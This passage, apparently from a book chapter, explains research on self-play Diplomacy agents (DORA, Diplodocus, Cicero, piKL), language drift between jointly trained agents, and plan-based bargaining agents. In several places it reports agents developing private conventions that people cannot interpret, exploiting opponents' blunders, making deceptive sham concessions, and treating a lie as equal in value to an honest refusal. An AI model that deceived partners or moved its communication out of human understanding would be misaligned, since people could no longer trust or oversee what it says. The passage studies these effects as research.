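| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

The two-player result separates the difficulty of choosing orders from the difficulty of dealing with allies. DORA mastered France against Austria, which has the same enormous choice of orders as the seven-player game but no allies. In the seven-player game, DORA scored below an equal share against six SearchBots.

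Weakness alone doesn't explain the seven-player DORA's score. If it did, a SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs, but it scored 1.1%. Each agent did badly as the outsider, which is what incompatible conventions would produce.

The cleanest evidence is the match between two DORA runs. Bakhtin and colleagues trained both with the same algorithm and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Two equally skilled players with compatible habits would each have scored about 14.3% against copies of the other. The two agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%, which shows that agents trained separately can fail with each other too. Human play had no part in this comparison, so the failure can't come from some peculiarity of people.

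The outcome of self-play depends on where it begins. The agent that started from human data scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. A newer network design doesn't explain this gap, because SearchBot rebuilt with the same kind of network scored only 13.9% against six copies of the original. The best version also kept its human-trained proposal network unchanged during the training games, and the researchers stopped its training early. During self-play, it therefore chose among orders that people might plausibly give. Later Diplomacy agents also planned with a penalty for departing from human play.

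SearchBot only stands in for people here, so the 36.3% does not measure performance against human players. Still, the experiment shows that more self-play can't be relied on to produce the human way of playing. More training makes an agent better at its own group's equilibrium, which is one of many.

### Three ways for language to drift

Words are conventions of the same kind. "Ball" means a ball only because speakers and listeners agree that it does, and two agents that learn together can agree on a different meaning without lowering their score. The result is *language drift*, in which the agents' words, or what they mean by them, gradually move away from human usage.

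*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) sorts this drift into three types. Its experiments use a game with pairs of cartoon pictures, many of which show children called Mike and Jenny. A speaker knows which picture is the target and describes it, and a listener sees both pictures and has to pick the target. Both get a reward of 1 if the listener is right and −1 otherwise. Most of the speakers had first learned to write captions from human examples.

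*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. One speaker trained for reward produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. *Semantic drift* is a change in what words refer to. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean "ground". The researchers measured structural drift by a message's probability under an ordinary language model, and semantic drift by its probability under a captioning model that was also given the picture.

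*Pragmatic drift* leaves a sentence fluent and true but changes what the listener takes from it. In one test, the speaker had to identify one of two pictures and wrote "Mike has a hat", though Mike had a hat in both. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener trained with the speaker picked the right one. The pair had developed a private meaning for the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target was the darker picture. With this kind of drift in negotiation, a person would understand an offer differently from the agent's usual partner. It is the hardest type to detect automatically, because checking the English doesn't reveal how a person would interpret it.

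To show that pragmatic drift can occur by itself, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker use only captions that people had written for the target picture. When the only thing training changed in the speaker was how it chose among the captions, the listener trained with it identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. Joint training had made the pair better at understanding each other and worse at communicating with people, even though every caption was still correct English.

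### The Facebook bots

The Facebook bots that supposedly "invented their own language" in 2017 showed structural and semantic drift. They came from the early trials of joint self-play and were not the agents that Lewis and colleagues later tested with people.

Lewis told Snopes, the fact-checking site, that the team had rewarded these bots for achieving their goal rather than for using good English. After thousands of conversations with each other, the bots were using words in ways people wouldn't. He also denied that the team had panicked or shut the project down.

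It is less clear whether the bots had a language. Lewis said they did "in some sense". Kahn interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest, which would make the repetition a way of counting. But the longer exchange in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) looks less orderly, and one reply is a single "i" followed by a row of full stops. The exchange is printed without the items' values or the final division, so readers can't check whether the repetitions carried information. Some may have been a code, and some may have been meaningless text that training never discouraged because it didn't affect the score.

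### Learning again from a partly trained copy

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues looked for a way to let both agents learn without losing their English. Their main test was a translation game that Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had designed to study drift. One agent translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the agents can turn the English into a code.

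The method borrows an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. It starts with agents pretrained on human translations, called the students, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together for reward for a limited time, 4,000 updates in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher that writes English translate a set of French captions, and train the student that writes English to imitate the results for only 200 updates.
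4. Hold that student's English fixed and train the student that reads it for 300 updates, so that it adapts to the new wording.

The students then become the starting point for the next round. The short imitation step acts as a filter because a student that sees the teacher's output only briefly picks up regular patterns more easily than odd ones, so it can learn useful improvements while dropping some of the drift. Lu and colleagues found that a separate language model usually assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a simpler game with artificial words, drift increased when students imitated their teachers long enough to copy everything about them.

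The translation results use BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human reference, where higher is better. The German score measures success at the task, and the English score measures drift.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| English writer frozen, German writer trained | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Both trained for reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
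| Both trained, with some human translations mixed in | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Both trained, with human translations weighted five times as heavily | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Freezing one agent preserved the English but achieved only about half of the possible gain in German. Training both agents for reward achieved most of that gain but halved the English score. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and did not lower the English score.

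Seeded iterated learning had only a small advantage over mixing in human translations. That simpler method resembles the imitation updates Lewis and colleagues added, and with a suitable weight it came within a point of the best German score. The same group compared the two methods again in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). The English of the agents trained with human translations suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, just as the reward and imitation updates began to pull the network in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided this collapse but left its agents worse at predicting human translations, because it never returns to human text. Combining the methods, by also training the teachers on human translations, avoided the collapse and produced the highest English score.

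The drift returns if the cycle stops, because the reward still does not depend on the wording. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

The evidence from people is limited. Twenty-two participants compared pairs of English translations and clearly disliked those from reward-only training, but the comparisons among the pretrained agent, the mixed method and seeded iterated learning were mostly inconclusive. Nobody played the game with the agents. The tests therefore measured structural and semantic drift, but not whether the two agents had developed private interpretations of good English. The method also did not always produce good English. It produced "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall.

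### Choosing among ready-made sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues instead trained a captioning model on human captions and froze it. For each target picture, the frozen model generates 20 captions without using the other picture. A second component, the *reranker*, uses both pictures to pick one caption to send. Reward changes only the reranker, so it can affect which caption the agent chooses but not how the agent forms sentences.

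In the most successful version, the reranker gives each caption s a score proportional to

p(t | s, both pictures) × p(s | target picture).

The first factor is the reranker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target t after reading the caption s. The second is the frozen model's probability for s, which favours normal descriptions. The first factor is low for "Mike has a hat" if he has one in both pictures, and the second is low for a garbled sentence.

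The researchers collected 400 human responses for each speaker. The table gives the share of correct picks on difficult pairs, where the pictures are similar and guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only, with no human captions | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained for reward | 82% | 62% |
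| Trained for reward and on captions together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model with the best reranker | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained without human captions is the language equivalent of DORA, nearly perfect with its partner and useless to people. Speakers that started from human English became less useful to people when the network that writes the captions was trained for reward. Of these methods, only the best reranker showed a statistically significant improvement over plain captioning. It scored 86%, close to the 87% for a simple rule that picked the most distinctive human-written caption.

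Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained the speakers with a frozen listener, the equivalent of fixed-partner self-play. The best reranker barely changed, at 87%. A captioning model retrained for reward, with a penalty for departing from its original wording, improved from 69% to 75%, but the speaker trained on reward and captions together fell from 71% to 68%. Freezing the partner therefore does not reliably prevent drift if reward can still change the speaker's wording.

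Reranking has limits too. A reranker that ignored the captioning model's probabilities chose "the tent is in the tree". A frozen model can write a false sentence, which may earn a high reward if it helps the listener. The method also needs at least one good candidate. That is easy to get when every candidate describes the right picture, but a general language model may produce 20 fluent replies that all miss the point of a negotiation. Fluent messages can still mislead, as the sham concessions in Deal or No Deal did.

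### Does better pretraining prevent drift?

These experiments used small networks that had seen little text. A modern language model starts with far more knowledge of English and may not need a new code to do a task well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless argues that agents trained together will tend to move away from readable messages. For drift that starts from natural language, it relies on the translation experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, which predates large language models.

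Sullivan and Koller (2026) measured drift more recently in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, though in models trained alone rather than in pairs. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems, either to imitate worked solutions or for reward when the final answer was right. The reward does not depend on the written reasoning, much as the reward in the translation game does not depend on the English. To measure drift, they showed three other language models parts of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to.

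The reasoning of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, while Qwen's was about equally easy to follow after either. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, while Llama and Gemma solved under 10%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that little occurs when reward only brings out what the model can already do.

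They also repeated each training run with five random seeds and had the resulting models read each other's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained for reward understood each other less well than those trained by imitation did. As with the two DORA runs, models with the same starting point and training method did not develop the same conventions.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that answers more accurately than people has drifted even if its English is perfect. The theorem therefore doesn't show that good negotiation requires strange wording.

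Strong pretraining thus seems to reduce drift on tasks that the model can already do. However, this was tested on only one set of problems, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its skill at mathematics. The result may not extend to pairs of negotiators, because two models that learn together can also adapt to each other. If it did, that would be consistent with GPT-3.5 getting better at Deal or No Deal with people after training on its own higher-scoring conversations.

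Pretraining also doesn't prevent drift in the conventions that agents form during a conversation. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), copies of GPT-5.4-mini had to develop signals for a set of eight objects. Their signals shifted late in the game and their accuracy fell, even though they weren't trained between rounds. Most conditions were run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

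## Penalising departure from human play

Starting joint self-play from human games helps an agent keep human conventions, but the score alone does not reward it for keeping them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, an algorithm that keeps a frozen imitation model alongside the planner and penalises a plan more the further it departs from what the model predicts people would do. piKL became the basis of two Diplomacy agents that did well against people, Cicero and Diplodocus, which plays the version without talk.

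### A price for unusual moves

The frozen imitation model is the *anchor policy*, written τ. In each position, τ(a) is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to choose action a. The planner may settle on different probabilities, π(a). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far they depart from the anchor:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

For each action, the logarithm compares how likely the agent is to choose it with how likely a person is. The sum averages these comparisons, giving most weight to the actions the agent chooses most often. It is zero if the agent plays exactly like the anchor, and positive otherwise.

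Suppose people in some position give one set of orders 90% of the time and another set 10% of the time. An agent that always gives the usual orders has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. An agent that chooses evenly between the two has a divergence of 0.51, and one that always gives the unusual orders has 2.30. The divergence is therefore small when an agent drops one of people's rarer moves, but large when it relies on one. If the agent relies on a move that people never make, the divergence is infinite.

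In piKL, each player i maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected value, which in Diplomacy is a predicted share of the final score, and π_−i stands for what the other players do. The *anchor strength*, λ, sets how heavily departures from human play are penalised. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and at a very large λ the player copies the anchor.

AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II, had already used a penalty of this kind during self-play, mainly to help it explore. Jacob and colleagues used the penalty to predict what people would do and applied it while the agent was planning a move.

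### One round of piKL

The value of a set of orders depends on what the other six players do, and they are planning too. As with regret matching, piKL deals with this by simulating many rounds of the same turn. It first lists up to 30 likely actions for each player. In every round it then does the following for each player:

1. For each listed action, it looks up Q(a), the average value that the action would have had against the others' choices in earlier rounds.
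2. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp{(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)}.
3. It draws one action from those probabilities.
4. It uses a value network to estimate what each of the player's listed actions would have earned against the orders just drawn for everyone else, and updates the averages.

The number κ makes the early rounds, which rest on few samples, less decisive. It shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, and the rule then becomes

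π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The planner therefore starts with the human probability of an action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. In the example, suppose the usual orders have an average value of 0.2 (20% of the final score) and the unusual ones 0.3 (30%). The table shows the rule's effect at three anchor strengths.

| Anchor strength λ | Factor by which the odds of the unusual orders rise | Usual orders | Unusual orders |
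|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

An advantage equal to λ multiplies an action's odds by e, or about 2.7. At λ = 0.1, that is an advantage of ten percentage points of the final score. The 77–23 mixture gives the highest score after the penalty at that setting. Always giving the unusual orders would score 0.3 but incur a penalty of 0.23, leaving 0.07. Copying people exactly would score 0.21 with no penalty, and the mixture scores 0.216 after its penalty.

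Suppose those averages come from nine rounds, and in the tenth the other players' orders happen to suit the usual orders. The value network scores the usual orders at 0.3 and the unusual ones at 0.1. The averages become 0.21 for the usual orders and 0.28 for the unusual ones, and at λ = 0.1 the probability of the usual orders rises from 77% to 82%. After the last round, Jacob and colleagues' agent plays according to its average probabilities over all the rounds.

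The anchor also helps players choose between equally good conventions. In the earlier example, France and Germany can defeat their enemy only if both go north or both go south. If people go north nine times out of ten, France's planner starts by assigning a 90% probability to German support there. North is then worth 0.9 to France and south 0.1, so at λ = 0.1 France is almost certain to choose north in the next round. Germany's planner reaches the same result. But two agents that already expected each other to go south would stay there, because the gain from a successful attack outweighs this weak penalty. The weak penalty works here because planning starts from human expectations.

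### Stronger and better at predicting people

Jacob and colleagues found that an agent can play better without becoming less human-like. In chess, they took imitation models trained on players of different ratings and added a standard search method that has a similar penalty built in. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100. The larger gain for stronger players fits the idea that they look further ahead, which a model that only copies their moves captures poorly. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both games, versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitation model alone.

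In Diplomacy without talk, the researchers measured how well piKL predicted people's orders in 226 games, and how much it scored when it played alone against six imitation models. At λ = 0.1, it predicted the orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted the orders less well than the imitation model, but improved on unpenalised search by about 6% in accuracy and 5% in score.

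Agents trained by self-play were far worse at predicting human orders. DORA's first choice matched the human order for only 29.1% of units. The human-started agent, which had done well against SearchBot, matched it for 37.8%. Starting its training from human data had therefore not kept its final play close to people's.

The benefit to playing strength is less certain. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and the same agent with regret matching and no penalty averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7, so the gap could be due to chance. The imitation model averaged 7.9%, so most of the gain in that pool came from planning, with or without the penalty.

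### Many types of player

A single λ models all players as equally attached to human habits. In the example, a planner that uses λ = 0.01 for its neighbour gives almost no probability to the usual orders, although people give those orders nine times out of ten. With λ = 1, it predicts that the neighbour will miss almost every chance to do better.

For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a distribution of values and called the method distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. In every round, each player draws a λ at random from the distribution and follows the same rule as before. Each value represents a type of player. High-λ types play much as the records suggest, and low-λ types choose the best move they can find. If half the neighbours have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.01, the planner gives the usual orders a 38% probability and prepares for both the habitual move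 and the strong one.

The agent chooses better when it expects human habits from other players, but it doesn't have to share those habits, and copying human mistakes would lose it points. During the rounds, the planner draws the agent's own λ from the same spread as everyone else's, because the other players don't know which type they are facing. The agent then uses a low λ to choose its actual orders. Diplodocus assumed an even spread over 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and used 0.0001 for its own play.

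When the agent's λ is 0.0001, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point multiplies an action's odds by 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrains the agent's own final choice. Human play influences the agent mostly through its predictions of other players, its estimates of what positions are worth, and the list of actions it considers. On the first turn, however, both the spread and the agent's own λ (0.01) are higher, which gives Diplodocus a variety of openings closer to people's.

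Two simpler designs use extreme values of λ. If every player has λ = 0, the planner looks for an equilibrium while ignoring human habits, as DORA did. If the others copy the anchor exactly and only the agent has λ = 0, the agent learns a *best response* to imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues also built this agent, called BRBot. It is the Diplomacy counterpart of the standard Deal or No Deal agent, and can likewise learn to rely on blunders that the imitation model makes but people don't. DiL-piKL's simulated players are harder to exploit, because even the high-λ types avoid sufficiently bad moves.

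### Self-play with a fixed anchor

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent took its value network from human games and used piKL only to plan. Bakhtin and colleagues applied the penalty during joint self-play, so it could also change what the agent learned.

The training loop is DORA's with two main changes: the networks first train on human games, and DiL-piKL replaces regret matching. On each turn of a practice game, DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds over up to 50 candidate actions per player. Each player then acts according to a randomly drawn λ, so the networks train on both habitual and calculating play. The anchor stays fixed throughout training, so the penalty always measures departure from the original model of human play, not from a recent copy of the agent.

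The value network matters because the planner looks only one turn ahead and uses the network to estimate everything after that. A network trained on the imitation model's games learns the value of a position when the players often blunder, so it will undervalue a defensive line that holds only with accurate play. DORA's network learns the value of a position when every player is DORA. Self-play under the penalty is meant to teach the network the value of a position when the players are competent and have human habits.

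Most of the improvement came from training the networks by penalised self-play. When Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL during play with networks trained only on human games, the agent did only slightly better than with ordinary equilibrium search. The gain was large with networks trained by penalised self-play.

### What the theorems prove

The two papers prove results for different kinds of game. Jacob and colleagues show that in any game, with any number of players, the KL divergence of piKL's average policy from the anchor can't exceed D/λ as the number of rounds grows, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. This limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, which would let an agent always choose a move that people make once in 22,000 turns.

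Bakhtin and colleagues also show that DiL-piKL is a *no-regret* method in any game. Regret is how much more a player would have earned, penalty included, by sticking to the best fixed policy in hindsight. A type's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The stronger results cover only two-player zero-sum games. In these games, piKL's average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error that grows with λ. DiL-piKL's policies themselves, not only their averages, converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with penalties. These theorems don't cover seven-player Diplomacy. As with regret matching, nothing guarantees a good score against people, who don't follow the algorithm, so the case for using piKL with them rests on experiments.

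### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with player types at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types at 0.01 and 0.1. The higher values kept Diplodocus-High's training closer to human play. The names refer only to training, since both versions used the same values of λ in actual games.

In games among computer agents, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The human-started agent averaged 20%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, all with a standard error of about one point. The choice of opponents may have favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the test population used DiL-piKL themselves.

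The test with people had 200 games and 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and four agents played 50 games each. The players knew that one of the seven was a computer, but not which. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid them by the hour rather than by result. The table also gives each player's rank by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the European power a player drew. The ranking covers the 43 participants, agents included, who played at least five games.

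| Player | Average score | Standard error | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% | 6 points | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 50 | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored well above an equal share of 14.3%, and about twice as much as DORA. These differences are around three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. DORA scored close to an equal share, so it was roughly average among these players.

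The smaller gaps are less certain. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot is 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. Each agent would have needed about 400 games for a 4-point lead to reach two standard errors. The tournament therefore doesn't show that modelling a range of player types works better with people than a best response to plain imitation. Games among computer agents do separate the two methods, but they don't test how well either works with people. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament also doesn't show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. In addition, the contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

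The researchers compared the agents' choices with people's in about 630 recorded games that the imitation model had not seen, to check whether training had moved the agents away from human play. Diplodocus-High continued to predict people's moves with high accuracy as its score improved. DORA and a version of the human-started agent that updated all its networks diverged from people as training went on, and they scored much lower against agents that play like people.

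### What the experts preferred

High prediction accuracy suggests that an agent follows human conventions, but people may still dislike dealing with it. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked three expert players to judge the agents. Each expert saw seven games played by each agent, one as each European power, without knowing which agent was which.

All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low on both questions, and one chose Diplodocus-High. However, two of the three chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like. One expert called it the most human-like of the four agents but also the one they would least like to work with, because it seemed "very much in it for itself". Another complained that it kept proposing the same alliance to a neighbour who had already refused.

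One expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", and another called it "very weak". They had studied different games, so some of the disagreement may reflect the games rather than their tastes. Three judges are too few to settle which version people would prefer as an ally, but the exercise does show that the most human-like agent may not be the most welcome.

The comments on the other agents describe how unfamiliar conventions look to human opponents. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone. One expert compared this to offering it to nobody, because a signal of friendship sent to all six opponents doesn't identify an ally. DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't allow for their resentment. An expert noted that when DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

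### How Cicero learned from talk without simulating it

Cicero also needed a value network, and dialogue made it harder to train one. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues had about 100,000 recorded games for *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, but a game's final score is a very noisy measure of the value of a mid-game position. Self-play could supply many more games. However, players in real games talk before they move, and generating every conversation for millions of practice turns would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

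The team left out the conversations but kept their effect on the moves. Suppose that in the human records, France and Germany go north together in half the games and south together in the other half, because they agree on a target beforehand. A model that predicts each player separately gives each a 50% chance of going north, so it predicts that they will go in different directions half the time. A model that predicts their orders jointly learns from the moves alone that the two always go the same way.

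The team's algorithm is called Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL. It replaces the separate anchors with one joint anchor, τ(a), which gives the probability of a whole combination of orders a = (a_1, …, a_7). The rule becomes

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Σ Q_i(a_i)/λ),

where the sum adds up all the players' values. If people never make a certain combination, the joint anchor rules it out, however attractive each player's part of it may be.

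This rule is too slow to apply exactly. With 35 candidate actions for each of seven players, there are more than 60 billion combinations. In training, the team therefore used an approximation called Correlated Best Response. On each turn it works as follows:

1. For each player's candidate actions, estimate the average value, drawing the other players' orders from the current joint policy network.
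2. Draw combinations of orders as if the players chose separately, each under the usual penalty.
3. Reweight every combination by τ(a) divided by the product of the players' separate anchor probabilities.
4. Train the joint policy network to take a small step towards the reweighted combinations, and the value network to predict their value.

In the example, the weight for both players going north is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5), or 2. The weight for one going north and the other south is 0, so the mismatches disappear. The algorithm takes only one such step per turn, and the rest of the calculation happens over later practice games. The anchor stays fixed throughout, as it does for Diplodocus, and λ is 0.03.

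The joint anchor helped when players coordinated. Against six simulated players whose orders matched as if they had talked, an agent with the new value network averaged 55%. With a network trained by Diplodocus's method it averaged 47%, and with networks trained only from imitation 45% or 46%. Among agents that chose their orders independently, Diplodocus's method did better, averaging 26% against 22% for the new one. A network trained on the assumption that players coordinate evidently evaluates positions inaccurately when they don't.

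Bakhtin and colleagues also tested how much self-play added to the complete talking agent. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0%. When they replaced its value network with one trained only on human games, it averaged 25.8%. Against six copies of the full Cicero, this modified version got 8.2%, well below an equal share. Nobody tested the modified version against people, so the benefit of self-play in games with people remains an inference.

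In real games Cicero, like Diplodocus, modelled other players as staying closer to human play than it did itself. It used six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3 for the other players, and 0.003 for choosing its own orders. It raised λ for other players in volatile positions, because the team had the impression that people react less to a given difference in value when the outcome is very uncertain. The anchor at this stage did take account of the messages, which is how a conversation could change Cicero's plans.

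### Moves from self-play, sentences from people

The network that wrote Cicero's messages was trained only by imitation, on almost 13 million messages that people had sent. Self-play trained two other networks, the value network and the joint policy network, neither of which processes text. Because the message-writing network was never trained on reward, the kinds of language drift seen in jointly trained speakers and listeners could not develop. Its messages could still be wrong or confusing, but their errors were typical of a model trained to imitate people.

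Because of this separation, Cicero could learn from self-play which positions and combinations of orders are valuable, but not which way of asking for support works or how an apology affects next year's alliance. The value network takes the board and recent orders as input, so if a lie and an honest refusal lead to the same orders, it gives both the same value, even though the deceived player may remember the lie for the rest of the game.

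The penalty doesn't make up for this, because it depends on how often people take an action, not on how they feel about it. If betrayal in a certain position is common in the records, the penalty for it there is small. In both agents, then, the anchor mainly kept play close to human conventions. Cicero learned to write intelligible English by imitation, and its conduct towards its partners depended on other parts of the system.

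### Teaching the same target to a language model

Later work applied the penalty to language models. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained one to play Diplomacy without talk. An older imitation model, DipNet, played the practice games and served as the anchor, and piKL calculated the value of its possible orders. The language model then learned to reproduce piKL's choices. It reads a description of the board and writes the order for one unit at a time, given the orders it has already written, which breaks an enormous choice into small ones. Against six DipNets, the model averaged 29.4%, but when it had to write all its orders in one step, it averaged 0.8%, even after training.

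In a pool of five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Xu and colleagues put DipLLM's training data at 1.5% of Cicero's, though they had to estimate Cicero's from the computing hardware it used. Neither agent searched during play in the pool, which removed a large part of Cicero's design. In a separate test against six Ciceros that did search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games.

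These results show that a language model can learn strong play from piKL's output with little training, but not that its play suits people. DipLLM had no human opponents, and Xu and colleagues compared its opening moves with piKL's choices, not people's. DipLLM also did not learn by self-play, which they suggest as a next step.

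## Planning the moves first and wording them second

Cicero learned strategy through self-play and language by imitation, so its designers needed a way to make its messages support its plans. They had the planner choose the moves first and pass them to the network that writes the messages. Researchers had already similarly separated planning from wording in bargaining agents, mainly to keep reward training from degrading the agents' language.

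### Rewarding plans instead of words

In Lewis and colleagues' reward training, every word is a separate action. A typical player of Deal or No Deal writes about 25 words in a conversation and picks each from a vocabulary of about 2,700, but makes only three or four decisions about what to offer. The score comes only at the end and doesn't show which words earned it. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) gives this as one reason why word-by-word training is slow and settles on poor strategies.

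It also damages the language, because the same numbers in the network determine both the offer and the wording. An update that makes the agent hold out for the hat can also change how it builds sentences. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that agents trained only for reward in a translation game became repetitive and spread their choices too evenly over the vocabulary. Adding a reward for fluency reduced the drift, but the agents then overused common grammatical words, and their messages still lost their original meaning.

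The alternative is to insert a plan, z, between the conversation so far, c, and the message, x. The agent chooses a plan with probability p(z | c) and then words it with probability p(x | z, c). Reward training adjusts only the first of these, using

R × ∇ log p(z | c)

once per message, where R is the credit for the result, instead of a similar term for every word. The part that writes sentences stays as imitation training left it.

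### Dialogue acts in price bargaining

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used plans that people can read. They took 1,402 advertisements from Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, and paid crowd workers to haggle over the items. This produced 6,682 conversations. Both players saw the listing price, but only the buyer saw a target price, set at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price.

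In one conversation, the buyer of a $275 television suggests $150. He et al. reduce this message to a *dialogue act*, propose(150). The seller answers that $150 is too low and offers $245 with free delivery. This reply becomes counter(245), which records the price and omits everything else, including the delivery.

The agent has three parts. A parser uses keywords and prices to turn the partner's message into an act. A manager, which receives the acts but not the words, chooses the next act. A generator then finds a message that a person sent in a similar situation and fills in the new price. Reward training changes only the manager, so it can't affect the agent's English.

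The researchers trained agents to get the best price by having them practise against a frozen imitation model, then had the agents bargain with crowd workers. A deal scored 1 at the agent's own target and 0 halfway between the two players' targets. The seller's target was the listing price. The television sold for $225, which scored about 0.2 for the buyer, whose target was $192, and −0.2 for the seller. The workers also rated how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable person, on a scale from 1 to 5.

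| Player | Human-likeness | Agreement rate | Value of deals to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Imitation, with acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Imitation, with acts and a compromise rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Reward-trained, word by word | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Reward-trained, with acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

Word-by-word training made the agent's messages very repetitive. Three sentences made up 81.6% of them, and the agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" before offering its target price. The comparison is somewhat unfair to word-by-word training, because He and colleagues left out the regular imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used to keep the language from degrading.

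The reward-trained agent with acts seemed much more human, but it reached a deal in only 22% of its negotiations. It had learned to name a price and refuse to change it. In training, according to He and colleagues, its practice partner often gave in after a few refusals, whereas people became annoyed. The values in the last column evidently exclude failed negotiations. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, this agent averages −0.56 with people, compared with −0.11 for the imitation agent with acts. Separating strategy from wording kept the agent intelligible but did not correct the bad bargaining habits it learned from an over-agreeable partner.

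Separating the moves from the wording did make those habits easy to change by hand. In the agent with the compromise rule, a learned model chose the type of act and a rule set the price halfway between the two latest proposals. This agent had the highest human-likeness rating of any program in the test. At Deal or No Deal, a version with rules for trading items and its human partners averaged 5.2 points each and agreed 72% of the time, while the reward-trained agent with acts averaged 3.3 points and agreed 38% of the time.

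### Plans that a network learns

Hand-written acts work for bargaining over a price, but a richer negotiation needs more categories than a researcher can easily list. Yarats and Lewis trained a network to learn the categories from the Deal or No Deal conversations. The network assigned each message one of 50 codes. It was trained to make the codes help predict the rest of the conversation and the final division, but not the words of the message itself. "I want the hat" and "I need the hat. You can have all the books and the balls" could share a code because they propose the same deal.

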